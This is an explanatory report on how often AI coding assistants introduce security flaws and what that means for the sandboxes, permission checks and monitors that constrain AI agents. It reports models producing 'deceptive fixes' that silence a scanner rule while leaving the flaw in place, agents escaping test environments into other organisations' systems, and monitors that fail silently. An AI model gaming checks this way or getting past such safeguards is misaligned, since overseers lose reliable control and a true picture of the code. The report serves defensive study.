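Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, described 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex each build every application twice. Andročec used the same prompt both times, but added a paragraph the second time to ask for parameterised queries, strong password hashing, protection against cross-site request forgery and other standard measures. Several scanners then examined the code of all 400 applications and probed the ones that would run.

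The paragraph reduced warnings per application by 35%, and the effect was about the same for both tools. High-severity warnings about the agents' own code fell by nearly half. But the applications listed about twice as many outside packages, so they had more high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages. Some of the added packages were unnecessary, because the paragraph called for password hashing and secure sessions in every case, and the agents often added login packages to applications that had no users.

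The median time to build an application rose from 180 to 350 seconds with Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds with Codex. The paragraph doesn't seem to have stopped applications from running, since five applications failed to start without it and three with it. Andročec did not check whether anyone could exploit the reported flaws.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written code with real attacks instead of scanners, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. When the request did not mention security, the best of six agents, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that worked and withstood the attacks in 25.1% of tasks. Adding a one-sentence security reminder barely affected whether the code worked. It raised the security scores of three of the four models tested by 15 to 21 percentage points, but most tasks still ended in insecure code.

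Older models benefited less. In *Broken by Default* (2026), a general security instruction lowered the average share of vulnerable code from 64.8% to 60.8% across five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made almost no difference to errors in memory allocation. In *CodeAssay* (2026), a security prompt made programs longer but did not consistently reduce scanner warnings. It did no clear harm either, changing each model's share of correct programs by at most 2.7 percentage points. Newer models may respond better because they know more about secure programming, but these studies also used different tasks and measures.

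Specific instructions can help far more than general ones. Xu and colleagues got safe code nearly three times as often when they listed the likely weaknesses as when they made a general request. A model can write the list for a developer who doesn't know what to include.

Instructions to AI agents can reduce some security flaws without preventing all of them. Sun and colleagues told agents to follow good security practice, but insecure code elsewhere in a project still influenced them. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) compared eight combinations of prompts, models and agent software, and none prevented every flaw tested. Asking for "production-ready" software, one of the most effective changes, cut the rate of flaws classed as "hidden security rules" from 24.2% to 6.1%, but the rate for "insecure instructions" rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. In 90 of the 434 runs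 that produced a flaw, the agent had identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

### Training models to write secure code

Training could make models write secure code without being asked. In small models, Improta, Tufano and colleagues nearly halved security warnings by filtering the training data, and Le and colleagues got better results from rewards based on attacks than from rewards based on static analysis.

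*SecureVibe* (2026) describes a method of training coding agents, based on comparing how stronger and weaker agents work. The researchers labelled each point at which an agent planned for a security problem, wrote a protection against it or tested that protection. Writing protections had the strongest link with passing the security tests (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match), followed by planning (0.29) and testing (0.20). These correlations suggest what to teach an agent, but don't show that this training would make the code safer.

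Training can damage a model's other abilities, as Spracklen and colleagues found when they trained models to stop inventing packages. A poorly chosen reward can also teach a model to pass a scanner's checks without writing safer code. Most development teams can't use this remedy because only the companies that own commercial assistants can retrain them.

### Scanner results fed back to the assistant

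After the assistant writes the code, a scanner can check it and send back any warnings. The assistant then revises the code, and the scanner checks it again. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) tested this method on 50 Terraform files and 20 Kubernetes files with known misconfigurations.

One Terraform file described servers with unencrypted disks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by changing a different setting:

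```hcl
# What the model changed (the value had been true)
associate_public_ip_address = false

# What the warning called for
root_block_device {
  encrypted = true
}
```

The change stopped the servers from receiving public internet addresses but left the disks unencrypted. A reviewer might well have accepted it because it looks like a security improvement. The scanner, Checkov, repeated its warning, and the model made the right change on its second attempt.

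A repair counted as successful if the file was valid, the original warning was gone and no new warning appeared. The table shows the share of Terraform repairs that passed each check, after a single attempt and after up to three attempts with feedback.

| Model | Attempts | Valid file | Original warning gone | No new warning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One | 100% | 46% | 100% | 46% |
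| Claude Opus 4.6 | With feedback | 100% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 100% | 44% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With feedback | 100% | 76% | 92% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | One | 100% | 52% | 88% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | With feedback | 100% | 74% | 94% | 70% |

The gain seems to come mainly from feedback on why an attempt failed. The single-attempt prompt asked for a repair without naming the problem. Chauhan also tested a single attempt with a prompt that named the warning and required a fixed answer format, but the success rate was only 32% to 42%. Kubernetes files were easier, and both Claude models repaired all 20 on the first attempt.

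Feedback added little time or expense. For Claude Opus 4.6, across both kinds of file, it raised the average time from 6.4 to 15.2 seconds and the cost of each successful repair from about 3 to 5 cents. Feedback occasionally made results worse. When given feedback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to repair three Terraform files that it had repaired without it, although it repaired 15 others that it had previously failed to repair.

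The biggest weakness of the experiment is that it used Checkov both to provide feedback and to grade the result. A change that left a flaw in place but stopped Checkov from detecting it would have counted as a successful repair.

### How a repair can silence the scanner and leave the hole

A model can change the pattern that a scanner looks for without solving the problem. Suppose a settings file gives the online shop's search function access to everything in the company's cloud account. The asterisk below means "all resources", and a simple scanner rule might look for exactly this text:

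```json
"Resource": "*"
```

A model asked to clear the warning could put the asterisk in a list:

```json
"Resource": ["*"]
```

The two lines grant the same access, but the rule no longer matches. A real fix would list only the resources the search function needs.

*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for repairs like this. Three older models tried to fix one Checkov warning in each of 96 Terraform configurations. The researchers had planted a flaw in 28 of these and taken the other 68 from public projects. Every repair went through five automatic checks. The last two used Terraform to plan what it would build and compared that plan with the one for the original file.

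| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original warning gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| No warnings of any kind | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Valid Terraform | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform can plan the result | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| Plan can be compared with the original | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

Each figure is a share of all 96 repairs, so a repair could fail one check and pass the next. The low figures understate how well the repairs worked. Few files were free of warnings, but the models had been told to fix only one warning. Many of the public configurations couldn't produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair, because parts they depended on were missing.

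People then judged the 37 Gemini repairs that reached the final check. All 23 repairs of planted flaws were sound. Of the 14 repairs to public configurations, 3 were sound, 1 did not clear the warning, and 10 cleared it but left the problem in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these ten "deceptive fixes", referring to the result and not the model's intentions. The other two models produced nine and eight deceptive fixes out of 14.

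These numbers are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involved one Checkov rule, which Alsaid and colleagues describe as a check for unlimited permissions. Checkov's documentation lists that rule number as a check for network traffic logs, so it's unclear what those nine repairs changed. When the researchers supplied the missing parts and judged 31 repairs to public configurations, they found no deceptive fixes.

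When Chen, Bian and colleagues rejected every edit that triggered a new scanner warning, GPT-4o more often removed safeguards in ways the scanner did not detect. Rescanning the whole file may catch some bad repairs, since nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes triggered a new warning elsewhere.

### Review by a second model

A model can also review code for problems that no scanner rule describes. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write 26 short Python programs, ten times for each setup. A separate copy of the same model reviewed each program, and the original copy then revised it using the review and background on how attackers exploit such flaws.

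On average, two scanners reported 1.34 problems per program before the review and 0.78 after it, a drop of 42%. When the writing model also received the scanners' warnings, the drop was 57%. The same scanners graded the final programs, so some of the extra drop may come from fixing only what they detect. For Claude Opus 4.8, review alone reduced warnings by just 9%, partly because its first drafts had the fewest.

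Between 15% and 22% of the revisions introduced a new type of problem, depending on the model and setup. Surikov did not test whether the revised programs still worked, so a model could have scored well by deleting a risky feature.

AI models have quickly become better at finding and repairing security flaws. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* summarises a study in which researchers confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in code that developers had obtained from ChatGPT in real conversations. In September 2025, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of them and repaired 42 to 44, or 75% to 79%. A year earlier, GPT-4o had found and repaired about half.

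The researchers had used scanners to find the 56 vulnerabilities, so this result doesn't show how many flaws a model would catch that a scanner misses. The models also raised false alarms, such as flagging several possible types of vulnerability in a file that contained only one harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log. GPT-5.2 also raised false alarms in Le and colleagues' test. A team that acted on every warning would spend much of its time changing code that was already safe.

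### Human review

A person who knows what the software is for can notice when a change doesn't serve that purpose. In TerraProbe, human judges identified the deceptive fixes after Terraform had accepted the files and produced plans from them.

There is little direct evidence of how many AI-written flaws human reviewers catch in ordinary work. The 2026 experiments with developers measured the security of the code people submitted, not what a separate reviewer would have found in it. They suggest that many developers would be poor reviewers, since participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study rarely recognised that their own code was insecure.

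The main burden of scanning is the expert time needed to check the warnings. In the study of ChatGPT code, the scanners were fairly easy to run, but deciding which warnings were real took so long that it limited how many files the researchers could include. A team with little time for review could focus on code that handles logins, payments and permissions, where mistakes do the most damage.

### Tests that attempt an exploit

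The last check before release is to attack the running program. If an attack on the shop's search box returns other customers' orders, the flaw is real and not a false alarm. The attack also gives the assistant a concrete failure to fix, which raised the share of working, secure programs from 61% to 87% in Le and colleagues' experiment.

Someone has to write the attacks used to test the code, and a badly written test can give false confidence. Wu and colleagues had five security experts examine an existing collection of tests. The experts found that many of the tests checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, so code could sometimes pass just by including the right comments.

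The experts used a coding agent to help rewrite the tests for all 226 publicly known vulnerabilities they had selected. They accepted a security test only if it failed on the vulnerable program and passed on the repaired one. They also pasted the lines of the real repair into the vulnerable program as comments and confirmed that the test still failed. A development team can use the same method to check its own tests.

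Even a well-made exploit test covers only one kind of attack, and it needs a program that starts and runs.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

AI models also find many flaws that people have missed, so AI might eventually remove more flaws than it adds. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

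According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Wu and colleagues describe CyberGym as a test of whether an agent can reproduce a vulnerability, which is probably easier than discovering an unknown one.

A flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and fixes lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. In November 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers.

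Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, but KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers have fixed about 12% or 4% of the flaws reported to them, depending on the count.

Some of the gap exists because many of the reports are recent, but the number of fixes is also growing slowly. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 candidate flaws between September 8 and November 2, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes.

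Human checking is the main bottleneck. By November 2, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without this independent check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Both sides of this argument have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

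The ledger lists flaws in long-established projects such as the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL. People wrote most of that code before coding agents existed, so the ledger can't show whether assistants remove as many flaws as they introduce.

New code should also be easier to fix, because the developer is still working on it, nobody depends on it yet, and no outside maintainer has to read a report. A larger share of warnings might lead to repairs if most of them are real. KIberblick runs a small AI search for flaws and checks each one before reporting it with evidence the maintainer can reproduce. It reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, although the difference from Anthropic's rate could partly reflect which projects KIberblick chose.

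### What two imperfect checks leave behind

Teams often use more than one check, and the benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same flaws. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an assistant's code for the online shop contains 100 flaws. A scanner catches 60, a model reviewer catches 70, and one in five attempted repairs fails.

Suppose a scanner misses 40 of 100 flaws and a reviewer misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer catches 70% of the 40 flaws that the scanner missed, which leaves 40 × 0.3 = 12 that neither found. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the scanner also misses all 30 flaws that the reviewer missed, so neither finds those 30.

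| | Unrelated misses | Same misses |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the scanner | 60 | 60 |
| Caught only by the reviewer | 28 | 10 |
| Missed by both | 12 | 30 |
| Remaining after failed repairs | about 30 | 44 |

The last row adds the one-fifth of caught flaws whose repairs failed, but not any new flaws that the repairs introduce. In the second case, the scanner finds only flaws that the reviewer also finds.

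Models seem to fail on many of the same problems. In Chauhan's Terraform experiment with feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 4 of the 50 files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 and Llama 4 Maverick on 15. If those failures had been unrelated, all three models would have failed together on about 0.4 files (50 × 0.08 × 0.32 × 0.30). They failed together on four, which included every file Opus failed on. Chauhan attributes two of these shared failures to a limitation of the test, but the remaining two are about five times the expected number.

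That experiment measured repairs, but detection may follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If models also miss the same bugs, a team that already has one model reviewing its code would probably gain more from attacking the running program than from adding a second model reviewer.

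## What does this mean for the software that constrains AI agents?

Agent safeguards are software too, and two leading AI laboratories say that AI writes about four-fifths of their code. The safeguards probably contain some of the same kinds of flaws as other AI-written programs, but nobody has published how often they occur. Existing measurements cover websites, C libraries and cloud settings, and the most direct study of safeguard code covers five short files.

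### What an ordinary mistake does to a safeguard

Suppose the online shop lets a coding agent work on its website. The table lists the safeguards around the agent and what an ordinary error could do to each.

| Safeguard | Its job | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent's commands inside a closed-off copy of the project | Leaves part of the real system within reach |
| Permission check | Decides which actions need a person's approval | Approves more than the owner meant to allow |
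| Network rules | Limit which outside computers the agent can contact | Leave a connection open |
| Log | Records what the agent did | Drops entries, so the record has gaps nobody knows about |
| Monitor | Watches the agent's actions and raises an alarm | Stops working without an alarm |
| Test environment | Imitates a real system, so staff can study the agent before relying on it | Gives misleading results, or connects to something real |

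As with database settings, people quickly notice a safeguard that is too strict but not one that is too loose. A monitor that has stopped looks the same as a working one with nothing to report, because neither raises alarms.

Research on agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents, also suggests that many errors don't cause crashes. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) examined a sample of bug reports and found that only 5.5% of the bugs showed up as crashes, compared with 51.4% in deep learning frameworks. The most common cause of the agent framework bugs was misconfiguration, at 18.9%. The share of crashes depends on the sample, though. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) cites earlier work on three frameworks in which crashes made up 31.8%. In both samples, a team that relied on crashes to find bugs would have missed most of them.

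### The argument in four steps

The case for concern goes like this:

1. AI assistants introduce flaws at rates that researchers have measured.
2. Developers write agent safeguards with AI assistants.
3. Agent safeguards therefore contain flaws of this kind.
4. An agent can run into such a flaw during its work, or during a test, without any outside attacker.

The evidence that assistants introduce flaws is strong, but it doesn't provide a single rate to apply to safeguards. The measured rates vary widely with the task and how flaws are counted, and none of the benchmarks was designed to measure flaws in sandboxes, monitors or agents' permission checks.

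Developers might not write more secure safeguards without AI assistants, since the 2026 experiments found no significant difference between developers with and without one. A laboratory that banned assistants from writing its safeguards might end up with just as many flaws, or with fewer safeguards.

### Do laboratories write their safeguards with AI?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% a cautious figure, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automated tools.

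OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, estimates that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). He added that it was hard to know how much AI did not write. OpenAI also reports that its Codex tool produces 99.8% of the AI output inside the company, measured in tokens (small pieces of text). That figure excludes work by human programmers.

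There is some reason to be cautious about executives' estimates. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research judged that an earlier forecast of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was probably false, although he had said it was true. Anthropic's newer figure of 80% is more useful because it comes with a definition.

None of these statements gives a separate figure for safeguards. Even if AI wrote 80% of a company's code, people could have written every safeguard, as long as safeguards make up less than a fifth of the total.

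The closest statement is in Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Under time pressure, staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warns that teams in this position may accept changes they don't fully understand. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, listed the model's role in its own evaluation among his main concerns.

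Anthropic was worried that a model with harmful goals might interfere with its own test. It did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of such goals. An unintentional bug in the test code could also invalidate a test, and checking the model's goals would not reveal it.

At least one laboratory has used an AI assistant to work on the software that tests its models. It is unknown how much of the laboratory's sandboxes, permission checks and monitors an assistant wrote.

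### What studies of similar code have found

Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, studied five files from four open-source agent projects. Three deal with permissions, one calculates how quickly an agent's memories go out of date, and one is a page of instructions for running a coding agent. Kwon marks only one of the five, a list of permitted commands, as AI-generated.

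A quality tester who was not an expert programmer read the files first and noted eight problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then listed 49 defects when it followed a detailed procedure and 47 when the prompt simply asked for all design and security defects.

Some of the reported defects would weaken a safeguard. In one file, the code treated a user's approval for a single session as permanent. In another, the code relied on a language model alone to classify tools as read-only, with no fixed rule to catch its mistakes. Others would do less harm. One program returned "deny" on any unexpected error, which hides the fault from whoever has to fix it but doesn't let the agent do more.

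The totals of 49 and 47 are not counts of confirmed vulnerabilities. The model put more than half of the items in the lowest of its three severity grades, and a later blind check found that it had still rated severity too high. Kwon also writes that all 49 fit into four categories, but the published category counts add up to 41. The files came from projects that report passing their automated tests, though Kwon did not run them.

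The study covers five files, only one of them marked as AI-generated, so it can't show whether assistants write worse safeguards than people. It does suggest that short permission files in active projects can contain mistakes that routine tests don't catch.

There are larger studies of access rules in business software, which do much the same job as an agent's permission check. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model translate 372 rules from plain English into Rego, a language for rules that software enforces. A translation counted as correct only if it compiled, satisfied a style checker, and passed tests for both the access it should grant and the access it should refuse. With a single simple prompt, 15.3% of the translations were correct. The share rose to 50.3% when the model worked in stages,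 with automatic checks and repairs.

Some translations were broader than the original. The model might turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or leave out a condition such as "for their team". With the simple prompt, it dropped the condition from 60% of the rules that depended on ownership. But the 15.3% figure understates how many translations would have worked, because it also excludes those that only broke the style rules.

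The simple prompt also failed for 62.5% of the rules that forbid something, but that figure overstates the danger. One common mistake was to write a policy that refuses everything by default but omits the specific prohibition. Such a policy still refuses the request unless another rule grants wider access. The number of prohibitions tested may also have been very small, since the two published success rates, 37.5% and 87.5%, are exactly three-eighths and seven-eighths.

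*Reparo* (2026) distinguishes well-formed rules from rules that make the right decision. Models wrote access rules for existing software projects, and the researchers compared the rules' decisions with separately generated expected answers. After automatic repair, nearly all the rules were valid, but their decisions matched the expected answers less often when a decision combined more conditions. A permission check for an agent may have to combine several conditions, such as the command, the folder, the user and the time of an earlier approval.

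*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that subtle errors in access rules are not specific to language models. It gives the example of a model that should grant access to `project-data/*` but writes `project-*`, which also covers other projects' files.

Based on these studies, AI-written permission checks are likely to contain errors, including some that allow actions they should block. The studies provide little evidence about sandboxes, logs or monitors, and none about how often a laboratory's own reviewers would catch the errors.

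### Can an agent meet a flaw without an attacker?

A flaw on the shop's website matters only if an attacker finds it, but the agent runs into a permission check all day. If the agent can't finish a task one way, it may try another, and it may get past the check with something the developer never thought to test, even if it wasn't trying to get around it.

In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed that agents had left test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

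Neither company attributes the faulty setup to an AI assistant in its statement. Anthropic blames a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with the partner that built the tests, and in a later post gives misconfiguration as the cause of a fourth incident. OpenAI points to previously unknown flaws in third-party software and says some of its monitors were not running on the tests concerned. Meta disclosed a similar incident, and TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that it was also attributed to a misconfiguration.

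These cases support the claim that an agent can get past a safeguard without an outside attacker. They also show that configuration matters, since Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The disclosures do not show that AI assistants caused the failures. A person may have chosen the settings, and OpenAI's technical report says accidental security gaps often come from human error, several unrelated changes that combine badly, or a lack of security context. An assistant could make a mistake for the same reasons.

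The agents in these tests were also trying to break into computer systems, because that was their assigned task. An agent that updates the shop's website would have much less reason to test the limits of its sandbox.

### When several layers fail together

AI laboratories rely on more than one safeguard. OpenAI, for example, recommends several overlapping controls for each security goal and stresses that they should be independent.

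Suppose the shop's agent attempts something it shouldn't, and a permission check, a network rule and a monitor could each stop it. Each of them fails in 5% of cases. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or about 0.01% of cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as the same wrong assumption about file names. Those shared failures alone account for

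0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5% of cases.

That is one case in 200 instead of one in 8,000. The next table extends the example to other numbers of layers, showing how many of 100,000 attempts would get past all of them.

| Number of layers | Unrelated failures | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 250 | about 700 |
| 3 | about 12 | about 510 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | about 500 |

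With shared failures, a fourth layer makes almost no difference. Finding the common cause would help far more. If only one failure in a hundred were shared, about 60 attempts in 100,000 would get past three layers.

Real flaws are less random than this. A faulty permission check usually lets the same action through every time, so an agent that finds the gap once can use it again. Nobody has measured what share of failures real safeguards have in common, and the one-tenth share in the example is an assumption.

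### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) provides some evidence that writing each layer with a different assistant would prevent fewer shared failures than a laboratory might expect. Kahn and Hastings asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini to each write the same three Python scripts, one to collect product data from websites, one to send templated emails and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed all nine scripts and grouped its findings into 17 classes of flaw.

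Nine of the 17 classes of flaw appeared with all three assistants, and 14 appeared with at least two. For example, all the file-sorting scripts took each file's destination from a settings file without checking it, so someone who altered the settings could redirect the files. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the type of task and not on the choice of assistant.

The study is too small to support strong conclusions. Each assistant wrote each script once, and another attempt might have produced different flaws. The reviewer could report at most five problems per script and reached that limit every time, so it may have left some out. Nobody confirmed the findings by hand, and they include minor problems such as unused code. The scripts do office work and have little in common with a sandbox or a monitor.

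The overlap is also less striking than it looks. The three assistants' flaws fell into 13, 14 and 12 of the 17 classes. If each assistant had drawn that many classes at random from the list, all three would have shared between seven and eight on average. This comparison overstates the role of chance a little, because the list leaves out possible flaws that none of the assistants made.

There is better evidence that models share mistakes. For example, all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. Layers can also share a flaw when one assistant writes them all, because agents tend to copy insecure code already in a project. A mistake in the shop's permission check could then be repeated in its monitor.

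Safeguards that work in different ways may still catch what others miss. Anthropic checked which of its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents it initially disclosed. Its live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two of the three. A new set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one. At least one safeguard would have worked each time, but three incidents are too few to estimate how often the safeguards fail together.

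### Reasons the risk may be smaller

The code that has to be right can be short. The files in Kwon's study are 100 to 219 lines long, which a person can read in an afternoon. A laboratory could let AI write most of its code and still have experts check every line of its permission system.

This is a good answer if the experts do it. Reading alone isn't enough, since the tester in Kwon's study read every file but did not list the approval that was meant for a single session and became permanent. Reviewers are also short of time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. It doesn't say whether safeguards get more careful review than other code.

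Developers also don't have to write a sandbox from scratch. Isolation programs such as Docker, gVisor and Firecracker are older than coding agents, and many organisations have used and tested them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares such programs by how much of their code an attacker can reach, what vulnerabilities they have had and how quickly their developers fix vulnerabilities. If a laboratory builds its sandbox on one of these programs, today's assistants are unlikely to have written most of the sandbox's code.

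However, someone still has to configure mature software, and assistants often write insecure settings. Mature software can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI found. Tests exist for both problems, but they are incomplete. *AI Code Sandboxes* describes one test that checks 51 properties of an environment for running AI-written code, and another that measures whether agents can break out of a container with a known weakness. The second had so far covered only Docker and similar containers.

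For the most important rules, a laboratory could go beyond testing and use a machine-checked proof, which is a mathematical argument that a program always follows a stated rule. Another program verifies the argument step by step. For the shop, the rule might be that no command outside an approved list ever runs without a person's consent. The proof would cover every command, whereas a test tries only some. Either a person or an AI could write the code, because the checker rejects a faulty proof from either.

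A proof can't show that the rule is the one the owner wanted. If the rule says `project-*` and the owner meant `project-data/*`, the program can follow the rule and still expose the wrong files. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* notes that it is hard to verify that even a short policy allows only the intended access. A proof also covers only the part of the system it describes, so a wrong network setting elsewhere could make the proof irrelevant. People still have to read the rule and check the settings around it, but that is much less work than reading the whole program.

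A reviewer who didn't write the code can help with the rest. Kwon argues that a model is likely to overlook its own mistakes because it reviews its work with the same reasoning that produced them. Kwon doesn't test this, but the study does show that different reviewers notice different things. The model found dozens of possible defects the human tester had not listed, but with either set of instructions it missed all three problems the tester had found in the page of instructions.

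Anthropic looked back at past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release and missed the rest. Anthropic credits that code to its engineers, so the result mainly shows how well Claude reviews code written by people. Claude might catch fewer bugs in code it wrote itself.

In a later test of 184 reviews, Kwon found that the reviewing model's strength mattered more than its instructions, and that the detailed procedure did no better than a one-sentence request. A stronger model from the same company may still miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code.

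Testing the running safeguard depends less on how anyone reads the code. OpenAI recommends that organisations have their own AI agents continuously try to break the most important security rules, because a later change can undo a protection that once worked. At the shop, such an agent could attempt a forbidden command every night and confirm that the permission check refuses it, the log records it and the monitor raises an alarm. A missing alarm would show that the monitor has stopped.
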